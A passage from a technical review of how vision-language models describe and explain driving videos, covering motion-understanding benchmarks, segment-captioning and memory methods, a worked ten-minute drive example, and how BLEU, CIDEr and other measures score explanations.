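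| Choose the action (1,786) | Is the car turning left, driving straight, stopped or starting? | 77 | 24 | 58 | 54 | 58 |
| Duration (124) | What did the car spend the most time doing? | 64 | 26 | 46 | 45 | 30 |
| Order (80) | In what order did the car start, drive straight and stop? | 88 | 30 | 55 | 59 | 41 |
| Find the action (770) | In which frames is the car stopped? | 50 | 42 | 45 | 38 | 31 |
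| Earlier or later (92) | Which came first, stopping or starting? | 100 | 48 | 72 | 59 | 65 |
| Find the object (405) | In which frames is a truck visible? | 63 | 59 | 68 | 57 | 29 |
| Average of the seven tasks | | 75 | 34 | 56 | 52 | 43 |

The three models had the best averages among the open general-purpose, closed and driving-specific models that Cannons and colleagues tested without extra help. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the two "find" tasks, which use temporal intersection over union, the measure Kim's group used to compare annotators' timings.

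The models do worst, relative to chance, at finding the frames in which something happens. The two closed models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini, score below chance on both "find" tasks, as does RoboTron-Drive. But people beat chance by only about nine points at finding actions and four at finding objects, and InternVL3-38B beats people on objects. Cannons and colleagues suggest that people lost points on actions because some labels are similar, such as "stopped" and "stopping", and because the correct answers follow segment boundaries, not exact frames. These two tasks are therefore a poor measure of how well anyone understands the video.

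The three models score roughly 30 to 45 points below people at naming an action, ordering several actions, and telling which of two came first. The two results about order are uncertain because people answered only about a tenth of the questions. People's 88% for ordering several actions apparently means seven correct answers out of eight.

The result for naming actions is much more reliable. People named 82% of actions correctly, compared with 61% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best unaided model on this task. At that rate, the model would misname the action in about five of the twelve five-second segments in a minute of driving, and its explanation would give reasons for actions that never happened.

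Training on driving data didn't help much. RoboTron-Drive averaged 43%, against 44% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size. Both closed models are small versions from 2025, so TAD doesn't show what the best current models can do. (Cannons and colleagues also propose two remedies, Scene-CoT and TCogMap, which give the model a written summary of each segment.)

### Forward or backward

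TAD questions require a model to recognise an action, find the right vehicle and follow instructions about the answer format. In *Mind the Temporal Gap*, Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) tested motion more directly. They made 200 videos in the CARLA simulator for each of six motions: forward, backward, left, right, accelerating and decelerating. Each scene contained a stationary object, usually a parked vehicle, as a reference point. They then asked six open video-language models two-choice questions, such as whether the car was driving forward or backward.

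When asked a plain question, all six models answered "forward" for every one of the 400 forward and backward videos, which gave each an accuracy of 50%. Models also repeated a single answer when tested on other types of motion. Qwen2.5-VL always answered "left", and MiniCPM-V 4.5 always answered "decelerating".

Sreeram's group then tried to get better answers. They put one labelled example of each motion in the prompt. They also retrained the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Finally, they left the models as they were and trained a one-layer classifier on the visual features that the language model receives. The retraining and the classifiers used 320 videos for each pair of motions, with 80 others for testing.

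| Accuracy (%), lowest and highest model | Plain question | Worked examples | Light retraining | Classifier on internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward or backward | 50 | 50–59 | 100 | 65–100 |
| Left or right | 50–67 | 49–73 | 96–100 | 98–100 |
| Accelerating or decelerating | 50–56 | 50–77 | 83–100 | 66–98 |

The column for worked examples leaves out VideoLLaMA2, which doesn't support that kind of prompt. The newer Qwen3-VL gained most from the examples, reaching 73% on left or right and 77% on acceleration, but it stayed at 50% on forward or backward. Its left-or-right score fell to 61% and its acceleration score to 69% when the prompt instead told it to reason step by step about how the parked vehicle moved through the picture.

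Sreeram and colleagues conclude that the models encode motion but don't reliably use it in their answers. The classifiers are the main evidence. If a one-layer network can separate forward from backward using the same features that the language model receives, the language model must have received the information without using it. The retraining result is weaker evidence because retraining changed the models, so it mainly shows that they can learn the distinction.

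The simulated videos show the car from outside, whereas a driving model gets its view of the road from the car. When the car is visible, a classifier might recognise a motion from a single frame, for example from the angle of the front wheels. Sreeram and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the classifiers on single or shuffled frames, so the features may encode appearance instead of motion.

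They also recorded 60 real videos from inside a car, ten for each motion. All six models again scored 50% at telling forward from backward, while Qwen3-VL told left from right correctly in 17 of 20 videos. Sixty videos were too few to train classifiers, so the evidence that motion is encoded comes only from the simulated view from outside the car.

### Evidence from moving cameras

A second paper, *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026), found little information about camera movement inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the same six models. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish zooming in, zooming out, panning left and panning right reached 39.3% accuracy at the vision encoder and 32–37% in the later stages, compared with 25% by chance. The encoder's output did contain information about whether a video was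 running forward or in reverse, but that information faded in the late layers of the language model.

Only the second result fits Sreeram's account. The videos and classifiers differed, which may explain the conflict. Sreeram's own classifier for this model dropped from at least 91% to exactly 50% on all three pairs when it pooled the features first, so a failed classifier doesn't prove that the information is missing. It is still unclear whether these models lose track of the car's motion when they process the images or when they write the answer. This matters to engineers because better prompts or light retraining of the language model can't recover information that the vision encoder never captured.

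The errors also occur in footage from inside real cars. Sethuraman and colleagues asked eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to detect lane changes. The models' F1 scores were between 14% and 31%, while people scored 100% on a sample of 50 clips. The models scored low mostly because they missed lane changes, which they would therefore be unable to explain.

Schäfer, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EgoDyn-Bench*, ran the frame-order test that Sreeram's study lacks, but they tested the models' answers rather than their internal features. They used 1,000 three-second clips, half real and half simulated, and computed the correct answers from the car's measured motion. On 14 kinds of question, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.9% with the frames in order, 39.0% with the frames shuffled and 37.0% with only one frame. The scores average the accuracy for each possible answer, so a model can't raise its score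 by always giving the most common one.

Larger models did somewhat better but still scored below visual odometry, an older method that calculates the camera's movement from points it tracks between frames. On the six questions that geometry alone can answer, visual odometry scored 63.8%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.6%, and GPT-5.1 scored 55.1%.

When Schäfer and colleagues replaced the images with a text summary of the car's motion, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose to 59.6%. A real car already measures its speed and turning rate, so a system that explains its own driving doesn't have to work them out from video. But those readings don't show whether the SUV ahead braked first, and justifications often depend on that kind of information.

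Some of the gap between models and people may come from the test format. Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, tested more than 25 mostly older models on sequences of up to ten frames. The best model averaged 57%, and the best person scored 65%. But that person watched an animation, while the models mostly received the frames side by side in one picture. Nobody who used the side-by-side pictures scored above 56%.

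### Six cameras and a stronger model

A driver who wants to change lanes also has to know what is beside and behind the car. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?*, therefore built MVDriveBench, a benchmark that uses five-second videos combining six camera views. They tested 23 multimodal large language models (MLLMs, a class that includes VLMs) on 4,303 questions of twelve types. A large model drafted the questions and answers, and people removed the faulty ones.

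People scored 88.5 out of 100. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, came closest with 80.1, while models specialised for driving or robotics scored between 45.7 and 54.4. GPT-5.5 did worst on questions about motion, averaging 68.9, compared with 86.7 for people.

The individual scores suggest that the strongest models generally don't share the "forward" habit of small open models. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8 on the recording car's own motion, close to the human score of 88.8. On tracking other objects, it scored only 61.2, while humans scored 90.1. This is a serious weakness for explanations, since a car often brakes because of what another road user did a moment earlier.

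Liu and colleagues chose scenes in which the front camera shouldn't be enough. But when given only that camera's view, GPT-5.5 lost just 1.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost none, while Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, lost 15.1. The strongest models may be good at guessing what is likely to be beside the car, so their high scores are weak evidence that they followed events across all six views.

A model can also give good driving advice without understanding much of what happened. Cosmos-Reason1-7B scored 98.6 on questions about what the car should do next, above the human score of 95.9, but 28.1 on questions about motion. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to general knowledge about driving. A model like this could give a passenger a sensible reason for slowing down without tracking what the other cars did.

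### Minutes of driving, and questions about why

None of these tests has questions that span minutes of driving. TAD's videos last 20 seconds, and about three quarters of its questions concern only five of those seconds. Cost is one obstacle to longer tests. Durante, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIDEOWEAVE* that annotators have to watch long footage in full before they can caption it or write questions about it.

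Results on long videos from other fields are mixed. In *Video-Index* (2026), Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 85% of a sample of questions from Video-MME, a general test with videos of up to an hour, and 60% from its harder successor. The model received at most 600 frames per video. At that limit, an hour of driving would be cut to one frame every six seconds, so a car could cut in and leave again between two frames.

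*HeiCo-FOCUS* (2026) tests models on long recordings of surgery. On its procedure-level questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 56.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.0%, while models given only the text averaged 27.8%. None of the ten models located events in time satisfactorily. Explaining a long drive also depends on knowing when things happened.

GPT-5.5 is the newest frontier model with a score on the driving questions above. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested newer models by having them steer a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a parking lot at low speed. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 never got past halfway. The test required the models to act on what the camera showed, not to answer questions about earlier events.

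Questions about why a car acted exist only for very short clips. MVDriveBench has a category on whether the car's behaviour was reasonable, in which GPT-5.5 scored 92.9 and people scored 89.5. But the reference answers are an observer's view of five seconds of video, so a high score shows only that a model can justify a manoeuvre plausibly.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines causes more strictly. An object counts as an active cause if the car would be moving differently had the object been absent for the past two seconds. A green light can be an active cause. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is "dormant", because they would matter only if they stepped out. A parked car off to the side is a "distractor".

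Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the causal diagrams behind the 7,285 questions, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the diagrams. Most questions had only two possible answers. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of all the questions correctly, and four models did worse than random guessing. The two-second limit excludes causes from much earlier in the drive, such as a speed limit sign the car passed minutes before.

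Longer videos alone wouldn't be enough to test long explanations, because a model can correctly report that a car stopped, waited and turned left even if it can't determine whether the car waited for the light or for oncoming traffic. A test would also need questions whose answers depend on events minutes earlier, such as why the car is in the right-hand lane, and a record of the actual reasons to check the answers against.

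## Explaining a long drive without annotated examples

Few written explanations of long drives exist, so engineers who want to explain a minute or more of driving build on models trained for other tasks, such as matching pictures with phrases, captioning short clips or reading long texts. These models can produce an account of a long drive without having trained on examples of such accounts. Getting the reasons right is harder when an action and its reason are far apart in the drive.

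### Scoring each frame against a list of phrases

Echterhoff and colleagues used a concept bottleneck, a layer that converts a model's input into scores on human-readable concepts before the model makes a prediction. Their model predicts a human driver's steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead. It uses camera images only through their scores on 643 phrases, such as "clear skies" or "a pedestrian crossing".

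GPT-3.5 wrote some of the phrases when asked to list traffic scenarios, for example ones involving weather or lane changes. The others came from scene descriptions in the nuScenes dataset. Nobody had to mark which phrases apply to which frame, because CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can estimate that. CLIP turns an image x into a list of numbers u and a phrase s into a list v of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

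sim(x, s) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A transformer then processes the scores for a whole minute, or 240 frames at four per second. A standard transformer compares every frame with every other, which takes 240 × 240 = 57,600 comparisons per layer. Echterhoff's group used a Longformer, which compares each frame only with a window of eight and so needs 240 × 8 = 1,920 comparisons, a thirtieth as many. For a ten-minute drive, it would need one three-hundredth as many as a standard transformer.

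But eight frames cover only two seconds. If a slow lorry appears at second 10 and the driver overtakes it at second 40, the model never compares those two moments directly. Information can pass between them either layer by layer through the intervening frames or through one summary position that is compared with all 240 frames. The model makes its prediction from that summary, which doesn't record which earlier moment mattered for which later one.

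### Do the phrases explain the driving?

Echterhoff and colleagues compared their model with black-box models, which use image features that people can't read. They tested on comma2k19, a set of mostly highway commutes, and on 20-second nuScenes scenes. The table gives average errors, with distances in metres and steering angles presumably in degrees.

| Model | Steering, comma2k19 | Distance, comma2k19 | Steering, nuScenes | Distance, nuScenes |
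|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 random concepts | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CLIP image features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision transformer features | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet features | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| GapFormer, an earlier black-box model | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The full concept model does well on distance for the commutes, where GapFormer is the only black-box model that beats it. On steering for the same drives, every black-box model has less than an eighth of the full concept model's error. GapFormer beats the full concept model in all four columns.

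Using 100 randomly chosen concepts works much better than using all 643. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest this is because many phrases are near-duplicates or too fine-grained for small images. With only 48 random concepts, the distance error on nuScenes falls to 0.02 metres, but 48 phrases about a scene seem to contain too little information to locate the car ahead that precisely.

This precision more likely comes from the car's past speed, steering angle and distance to the vehicle ahead, which the transformer receives along with the concept scores. If two cars' speeds differ by one metre per second, the gap between them changes by only 0.25 metres between frames at four frames a second. A model could therefore predict the gap closely just by repeating the last reading. These inputs bypass the bottleneck, so the phrases may contribute little to the prediction they are supposed to explain.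 Testing a version with the sensor history but no images would show how much the phrases contribute, but the published tables don't include one.

Human raters judged whether the phrases fit the scene. For 50 short clips from each dataset, three crowd workers rated the three phrases that appeared most often among the top ten for each frame. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct in 94% of the nuScenes clips and 90% of the comma2k19 clips. In the individual ratings, all three were correct in only 23% of cases for nuScenes and 19% for comma2k19. On average, 58% of the phrases were correct for nuScenes and 52% for comma2k19.

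A phrase can describe the scene correctly without explaining the model's prediction, because the model lists the phrases that best match the image, not the ones that most affect its prediction. "Clear skies" could top the list for a whole minute without affecting the predicted distance. Echterhoff and colleagues found that, across many frames, short gaps went with phrases about nearby vehicles, and long gaps with phrases about a clear view or night driving. That pattern is plausible, but it doesn't explain why one driver dropped back at a particular moment.

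The researchers also wanted to choose when to explain, because explaining continuously would produce 240 lists of phrases a minute. They propose using the transformer's attention as a signal and give three example scenes. Attention rose when the car passed a trailer and when it reached a junction in the rain, but fell when a lane change left the road ahead clear. A system that explained only the peaks would have missed the lane change. Three examples also can't show how often attention changes when nothing worth explaining has happened.

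### Cutting the drive into segments

A VLM that can describe five seconds of driving can describe ten minutes in pieces, and a language model can then read the descriptions. Cannons and colleagues built a method of this kind, Scene-CoT, and tested it on TAD, their benchmark of 20-second videos. It needs no training and works in three steps:

1. It cuts the video into ten five-second segments, each overlapping the next by about half, and takes four frames from each.
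2. For each segment, it asks a VLM to describe the scene, then the car's own motion, then the motion of nearby vehicles, and finally to summarise the motions in a fixed format.
3. It gives the scene descriptions and summaries to a language model in chronological order, along with the question. The language model doesn't receive any images.

Cannons's group also built TCogMap, which gives the VLM a written description of the car's own motion. A program generates the description from the car's recorded positions and headings. It labels a segment "stopped" if more than half of the speed readings are below 0.2 metres per second. Otherwise, it labels the segment a turn if the heading changed by more than 10 degrees or, failing that, a lane change if the car moved sideways fast enough. If neither applies, it compares the speeds at the start and end of the segment and labels the car as starting,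 stopping or driving straight. The VLM receives these labels together with all of the roughly 40 frames.

| Average score on TAD (%) | Frames only | Scene-CoT | TCogMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.5 | 48.7 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.2 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 50.5 | 51.9 | 61.5 |
| InternVL3-14B | 52.4 | 51.8 | 63.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 56.5 | 54.0 | 65.7 |
| RoboTron-Drive | 42.6 | 48.7 | 51.6 |
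| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 41.2 | 49.4 | 52.6 |

Scene-CoT raises the scores of the weaker models and lowers those of the stronger ones. Cannons and colleagues suspect that larger models represent a video better internally than a written description can. The scores support this. With Scene-CoT, all seven models score between 48.7% and 54.0%, regardless of how well they did without it, which suggests that the written descriptions limit how well the models can do.

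The results on order are more worrying for long drives. When asked which of two actions came first, the models scored 45% to 55% with Scene-CoT, compared with 48% for guessing. Scene-CoT lowered InternVL3-38B's score from 72% to 55%, even though the language model received the descriptions in the right order. The model's score rose to 80% with TCogMap, so a likely cause is that the descriptions name the actions wrongly. Scene-CoT did better on the order of several actions, scoring 55% to 60%, compared with 30% for guessing.

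TCogMap's gains depend heavily on how the motion information is presented. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-32B the raw positions and headings as numbers raised its score by only one point, while the labels raised it by almost nine. This fits Sreeram and colleagues' finding that video models often fail to use the motion information they have. On five of the seven tasks, InternVL3-8B scored higher with only the labels than with only the images.

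The labels describe only the system's own car. InternVL3-8B gained 13.0 points on questions about that car but only 4.6 on questions about other vehicles, where Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 2.9 points. The thresholds also suit city streets better than motorways. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car at 100 km/h turns by about 16 degrees in five seconds, so TCogMap would report a turn. A driver who takes nine seconds to move 3.5 metres sideways averages less than the lane-change threshold of 0.4 metres per second, so TCogMap would label the car as driving straight.

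Neither method was tested on explaining why the car acted. TAD's questions cover what happened and when, and Scene-CoT's prompts are for descriptions. A language model given those descriptions would have to infer the car's reasons from a list that wasn't written to explain them.

### Letting the driving model keep notes

Scene-CoT describes a drive from outside the driving model, and the car doesn't use its descriptions. Yan and colleagues' driving model, AD-Memo, writes its own short note every 0.4 seconds about objects that could affect its driving. It receives its earlier notes as input when it plans the next path, so they can influence the car's behaviour.

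All-way stops show why earlier notes help. In one example, the self-driving car and another car on its left are both stopped. The current image doesn't show which arrived first, but an earlier note records the other car's arrival, so the system can explain that it is waiting because the car on the left got there first.

Rules generated the training notes for these junctions from the tracked positions of the cars. For general driving, Yan's group first uses detectors to mark vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lights. GPT-5.6 Luna then selects the ones that matter, connects them to the car's action in a "decision graph", and generates the notes from that graph. Each link in the graph has a type, such as causal or regulatory, and a written rationale. This procedure comes close to labelling the links between events and actions automatically, but the links are rationalizations because the labelling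 model also knows the action the driver took.

On questions about arrival order, the model answered 33.8% correctly without notes, 46.0% with its own notes, and 89.5% with the rule-made notes. It could evidently use good notes but couldn't yet write them reliably. Reinforcement learning raised the score with its own notes to 51.7%.

Yan and colleagues also tried using the model's past reasoning text as its memory. On general driving questions, this scored 57.5%, compared with 58.0% without memory and 65.6% with the notes. They found that the reasoning text mostly describes the car's own actions and omits most objects on the road. The log of past explanations that Atakishiyev and his co-authors proposed for crash investigators would probably have the same gap, so investigators would also need a record of what the explanations left out.

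Repeated notes can be misleading. Yan's group tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Luna only the last frame of a clip, with or without notes from earlier frames. On LingoQA, it answered 62.6% of the questions correctly with the frame alone. Adding notes from a model trained on merged notes, in which each object keeps the same name over time, raised the score to 67.0%. With notes from a model trained on separate descriptions of each frame, the score fell to 60.4%. In one case, the notes repeatedly described the car as stopped, and GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly inferred that the light was red. Scene-CoT's overlapping segments could cause the same problem, because they describe one stop several times.

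AD-Memo's memory is still short, at most 50 notes, or 20 seconds. Under the labelling instructions, a sign is mentioned once and then left out until something changes, so a speed limit would drop out of memory within 20 seconds even while it still applies to the car.

Keeping all the notes would take little storage. A note for general driving averages 29 tokens, so the 1,500 notes from a ten-minute drive would come to about 44,000 tokens. The images would take 4.8 million tokens at the rate Yan and colleagues give for four cameras. A language model could read the notes when someone asks a question, so it would not need to process them all while the car is moving.

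"Long-term memory" means something different in other systems. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), the long-term store holds traffic rules and lessons from other drives, and the model can't write to it while reasoning. That store could supply the rule that cars must stop at a red light, but not the fact that this car passed a diversion sign four minutes ago.

A robotics paper, *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), uses a running summary that is more useful for explaining a trip. It lists the completed steps, the facts that still matter and what the robot intends to do next. Yan and colleagues deliberately left goals out of their notes, which is sensible for choosing the next six seconds of a path. But to explain a lane change made to prepare for an exit, the notes have to include the intention to take that exit.

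### What long-video research can contribute

Researchers outside driving have had some success captioning segments of much longer videos. *Perception Test 2025* (2026) reports a contest with questions about videos of city walks lasting an hour or more. Both leading entries used Gemini 2.5 Pro to caption short segments and then reasoned over the captions. The better one scored 78.0%, compared with 20.3% for guessing and 99.6% for people. The test had only 59 questions, but the result suggests that the approach can work with a strong captioning model, although Scene-CoT struggled with small ones.

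A question about a long video may not depend on distant events. Certificate length measures how much footage a person needs to watch to confirm an answer. *Enhancing Localized Reasoning for Long Video Understanding via Efficient Segment-to-Video Supervision* (2026) reports median certificate lengths for Video-MME of 26 seconds for short videos, 165 for medium ones and 891 for long ones. Explaining a drive can be difficult even when the certificate is short. For example, two seconds showing a speed limit sign and two seconds showing the car's speed may be enough to confirm a reason. That certificate is only four seconds long, but the model has to find both moments, which could be three minutes apart.

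*Attend Before Attention* (2026) introduces 268 questions about long driving videos and household videos, many of them five minutes long. The questions are about details visible only at high resolution. A model could answer each one by finding the right frame, without connecting it to anything else in the video.

Durante and colleagues tried to make training data for long videos by joining short clips and their captions. With two random clips per example, accuracy on Video-MME rose from 34.5% to 36.6%, but with sixteen it fell to 33.3%. When they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the joined captions as a coherent text, accuracy dropped to 21.6%. Random clips have no causal connection, so a model can't learn from them how one event leads to another. Joining consecutive clips from the same drive would preserve the real order of events, but captions written for separate clips still wouldn't describe how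 events in one clip led to those in the next.

Work on summarising driving videos mostly looks for one important event. *RoadTones* (2026) prompts for the key event in a video, such as a manoeuvre or an incident. In *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos*, Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi (2025) caption individual frames, find the frame in which an incident occurs and then write a report on it. Looking for one event makes sense for a crash, but a trip has many events, and most of them are routine preparations for later ones.

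*iFinder* (2025) comes closer to a trip summary. It prompts a VLM for a detailed, sequential caption of the car's actions, the traffic and events such as braking and turning, but not for an account of how one event led to another. The model in *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi Agent Reasoning* (2026) finds the start and end of each event itself, then writes a description and a rationale for it. These variable event boundaries suit a driving log better than fixed five-second cuts. But the model writes each text from that event's representation, so an earlier cause appears only if the representation retains it.

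### A ten-minute drive, segment by segment

Scene-CoT would divide a ten-minute motorway drive into 239 overlapping five-second segments, with a new one starting every 2.5 seconds ((600 − 5) / 2.5 + 1 = 239). Each segment has four frames and needs four prompts, so the VLM would receive 956 frames and answer 956 prompts. In tests by Cannons and colleagues, 40 prompts took 42 seconds. At that rate, processing the drive one prompt at a time would take about 17 minutes. Processing ten segments in parallel could reduce this to less than two minutes.

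Many of the descriptions would contain errors. If the VLM made errors as often as GPT-5.5 did on the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, it would misdescribe the car's own motion in about 32 of the 239 segments and another object in about 93. The estimate is rough because the benchmark's questions may be harder than describing a typical stretch of motorway. Adding TCogMap's labels would correct many of the errors about the car itself. But TCogMap as published wouldn't work on the whole drive because its VLM receives every frame at once, and the drive has about 1,200 frames at two per second.

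Six minutes into the drive, in segment 145, the car moves from the middle lane to the right-hand lane, although nothing is in its way. It takes an exit 50 seconds and about 1.4 kilometres later, in segment 165. A good description of segment 145 would be "The car changes lanes to the right. The road ahead is clear." The description of segment 165 would include the car leaving the motorway.

The link is missing from both descriptions, because the VLM handles each segment separately. The description of segment 142 or 143 might have hinted at the link, because the car passes a sign announcing the exit there. But the frames are at least 35 metres apart at this speed, so the sign may not be legible in any of them. Even if it is, a VLM asked for a general description might write only that there is a sign above the road.

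A language model that reads all 239 descriptions after the drive may still guess the reason, since drivers usually move right before an exit on the right. But the same list could come from a car that moved over to let a faster one pass and would have changed lanes for the exit later. If a passenger asks during the lane change, the description of the exit doesn't exist yet, and the likely answer is "because the lane was clear", which explains why the car could change lanes but not why it did.

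The car changed lanes because its planned route included the exit it took 50 seconds later. That route was already in the navigation system, so adding it to the record would restore the link between the lane change and the exit more reliably than a better description of the video would. It would also let the system answer the passenger immediately.

The record should also list events instead of overlapping segments. For this invented drive, part of such an event log could look like this:

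| Time | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Route leaves the motorway at exit 12 | navigation system |
| 3:02 | Speed limit sign: 100 km/h | camera |
| 5:56 | Sign: exit 12 in 1,500 m | camera |
| 5:58 | Instruction: keep right for exit 12 | navigation system |
| 6:00–6:04 | Car moves from the middle to the right-hand lane | position and heading |
| 6:50 | Car leaves the motorway at exit 12 | position on the map |

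A language model can now write "The car moved right because it was due to leave at exit 12 in 1.4 kilometres." This explanation is based on the car's route instruction, but it may not be faithful, because something else may have caused the lane change. To test this, an engineer could rerun the moment with a route that continues straight and check whether the car still changes lanes.

The route wouldn't explain why the car was driving at 100 km/h at minute six, so the system has to search back through the log to the sign at 3:02. Checking every pair of segments would take 28,441 comparisons. If merging left one event every 11 seconds, as in BDD-X, there would be about 55 events and 1,485 pairs, few enough for a language model to check.

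Search fails if the captions don't mention the sign, and a captioning model can't predict at 3:02 that someone will ask about the speed three minutes later. The car would have to keep the video, or at least some frames, so that the system could check it again once the question is known. *Active Video Perception* (2025) repeatedly searches general videos, including hour-long ones, for evidence to answer a specific question. In the example, it would look for speed limit signs in the minutes before the question, which is much easier than describing everything that might matter later.

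### What people still have to do

Echterhoff and colleagues compared 270 concepts written by GPT-3.5 with 270 adapted from human descriptions, and the GPT-3.5 concepts gave about half the distance error of the others on both datasets. People still removed duplicates and judged whether the concepts fitted the clips. The model also learned from human drivers' steering and distances, so using it on a self-driving car would require retraining it on that car's own decisions.

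Someone has to choose Scene-CoT's segment length and write its four prompts. The prompts matter a good deal, since InternVL3-8B scored 46.3% when the language model received only the general scene descriptions and 51.9% when it also received the motion summaries. Engineers have to set TCogMap's thresholds, and would probably have to set them again for motorways. Neither method requires anyone to label a drive, although people labelled the videos that Cannons's group used to test both methods.

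AD-Memo's notes come from rules and another model, but people defined the six stages of a car's arrival at a junction and wrote the instructions on what to note. Those instructions limit what a later explanation can include. If they leave out road signs or the planned route, the notes will not include them, even after more driving.

An event log would take more engineering than annotation, because the navigation system and sensors can fill in most of it. People would have to decide which events to keep and for how long, and then check some of the explanations against the complete record of a drive. To check the explanation of the lane change at minute six, a person would need the route as well as the video, because with the video alone they would be guessing at the reason, as the language model was.

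## Judging the text: overlap scores, model judges, raters and passengers

Researchers judge an explanation such as "The car moved right because it was due to leave at exit 12" in four main ways. A program can count the words the explanation shares with a human-written sentence, a language model can score it, people can rate it while they watch the video, or passengers can hear it during a ride. Papers often present all four kinds of result as explanation quality, but the four methods measure different things.

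| Method | What it measures | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap scores, such as BLEU and CIDEr | how much wording the text shares with a human reference | to compare versions of one model on one test set |
| Model judge | whether the text means the same as a reference, in a language model's estimate | to mark thousands of free-form answers |
| Raters | whether the text seems right to people who see the video | to check a sample of the text, or the model judge |
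| Passenger trials | comfort, trust and behaviour in the car | to decide which explanations to give, and when |

An explanation can do well on all four even if the reason it states had no influence on the driving.

### Counting shared words

BLEU looks at sequences of one to four words. Suppose an annotator wrote "because the light ahead has turned red" and a model writes "because the light ahead is red". Five of the model's six words also occur in the reference. So do three of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of these fractions, with a penalty if the model's text is shorter than the reference. For a text of c words and a reference of r words, the penalty is a factor of e^(1 − r/c), so here

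BLEU-4 = e^(1 − 7/6) × (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.846 × 0.537 ≈ 0.45.

CIDEr gives more weight to rare word sequences. A sequence that occurs in the references of d out of N clips has weight log(N/d), which is zero when every clip's references contain it. For each sequence length from one to four words, CIDEr takes the cosine similarity of the two weighted lists, then averages the four results.

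Suppose, for the same pair, that every reference contains "because the" and that all other sequences of the same length are equally rare. The single words that count are "light", "ahead", "has", "turned" and "red" in the reference, and "light", "ahead", "is" and "red" in the model's sentence. The two sentences share three of these words, so their similarity is 3/√(5 × 4) ≈ 0.67. For sequences of two, three and four words, the similarity is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.29, and the average of all four values is 0.46.

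The same calculation for two other sentences shows the weakness of both scores:

| Model's sentence | True of the scene? | BLEU-4 | CIDEr, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| because the light ahead is red | yes | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| because the light ahead has turned green | no | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| since the signal is against it | yes | 0 | 0 |

The false sentence scores highest because it differs from the reference only in its last word. CIDEr gives rare words more weight, but "red" is one of the most frequent words in BDD-X justifications, so it gets little. If "red" and "green" were rare enough to get twice the weight of the other words, the false sentence's single-word similarity would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

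Real models make this kind of mistake. In an example from *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, the reference begins "car is stopping" and the model's sentence begins "car is moving". The remaining eight words are identical, so the model's sentence has a BLEU-4 of 0.74 despite getting the action wrong.

Published BLEU scores pool the counts from a whole test set, so one unusual wording lowers the score only slightly. If a change to a model raises its score on the same test set, the model's wording has probably moved closer to the annotators', but the score doesn't show which of the model's sentences are true.

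### Comparing scores with people, and with other papers

Kim's best model had a CIDEr score of 69.52 for its justifications, while two annotators scored 97.49 against each other. A perfect match scores 1,000, because the usual CIDEr program multiplies the average similarity by ten and papers then report the result as a percentage. Two people explaining the same action therefore had an average similarity of only about 0.1.

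The gap between the model's and the annotators' scores is only a rough guide to how much the model still had to improve. Kim and colleagues scored the annotators on training videos and the model on test videos, and the weights of rare phrases depend on which references the program counts. They had also left out the pairs of annotations that disagreed most about timing. They call the measure CIDEr for the annotators and CIDEr-D, which penalises differences in length, for the models.

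Comparisons between papers can mislead much more. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, by Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze, reports that its method beat the state of the art on BDD-X explanations by a factor of 7.7 in BLEU. Both scores were very low, 2.53 against 0.33 out of 100. The 0.33 came from the researchers' own rebuilt version of Kim's model, which they trained on 70% of BDD-X because they couldn't obtain the rest. Kim's group had published 7.28 for the original. BLEU programs differ somewhat, so 2.53 and 7.28 aren't strictly comparable, but the new method doesn't appear to have beaten the original model.

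Kühn and colleagues made two changes to the rebuilt model. Having it predict each word's part of speech raised the score only to 0.42. Penalising it for ending sentences with empty padding and for misplacing the markers between parts of the text raised the score to 1.12. Both changes together raised it to 2.53.

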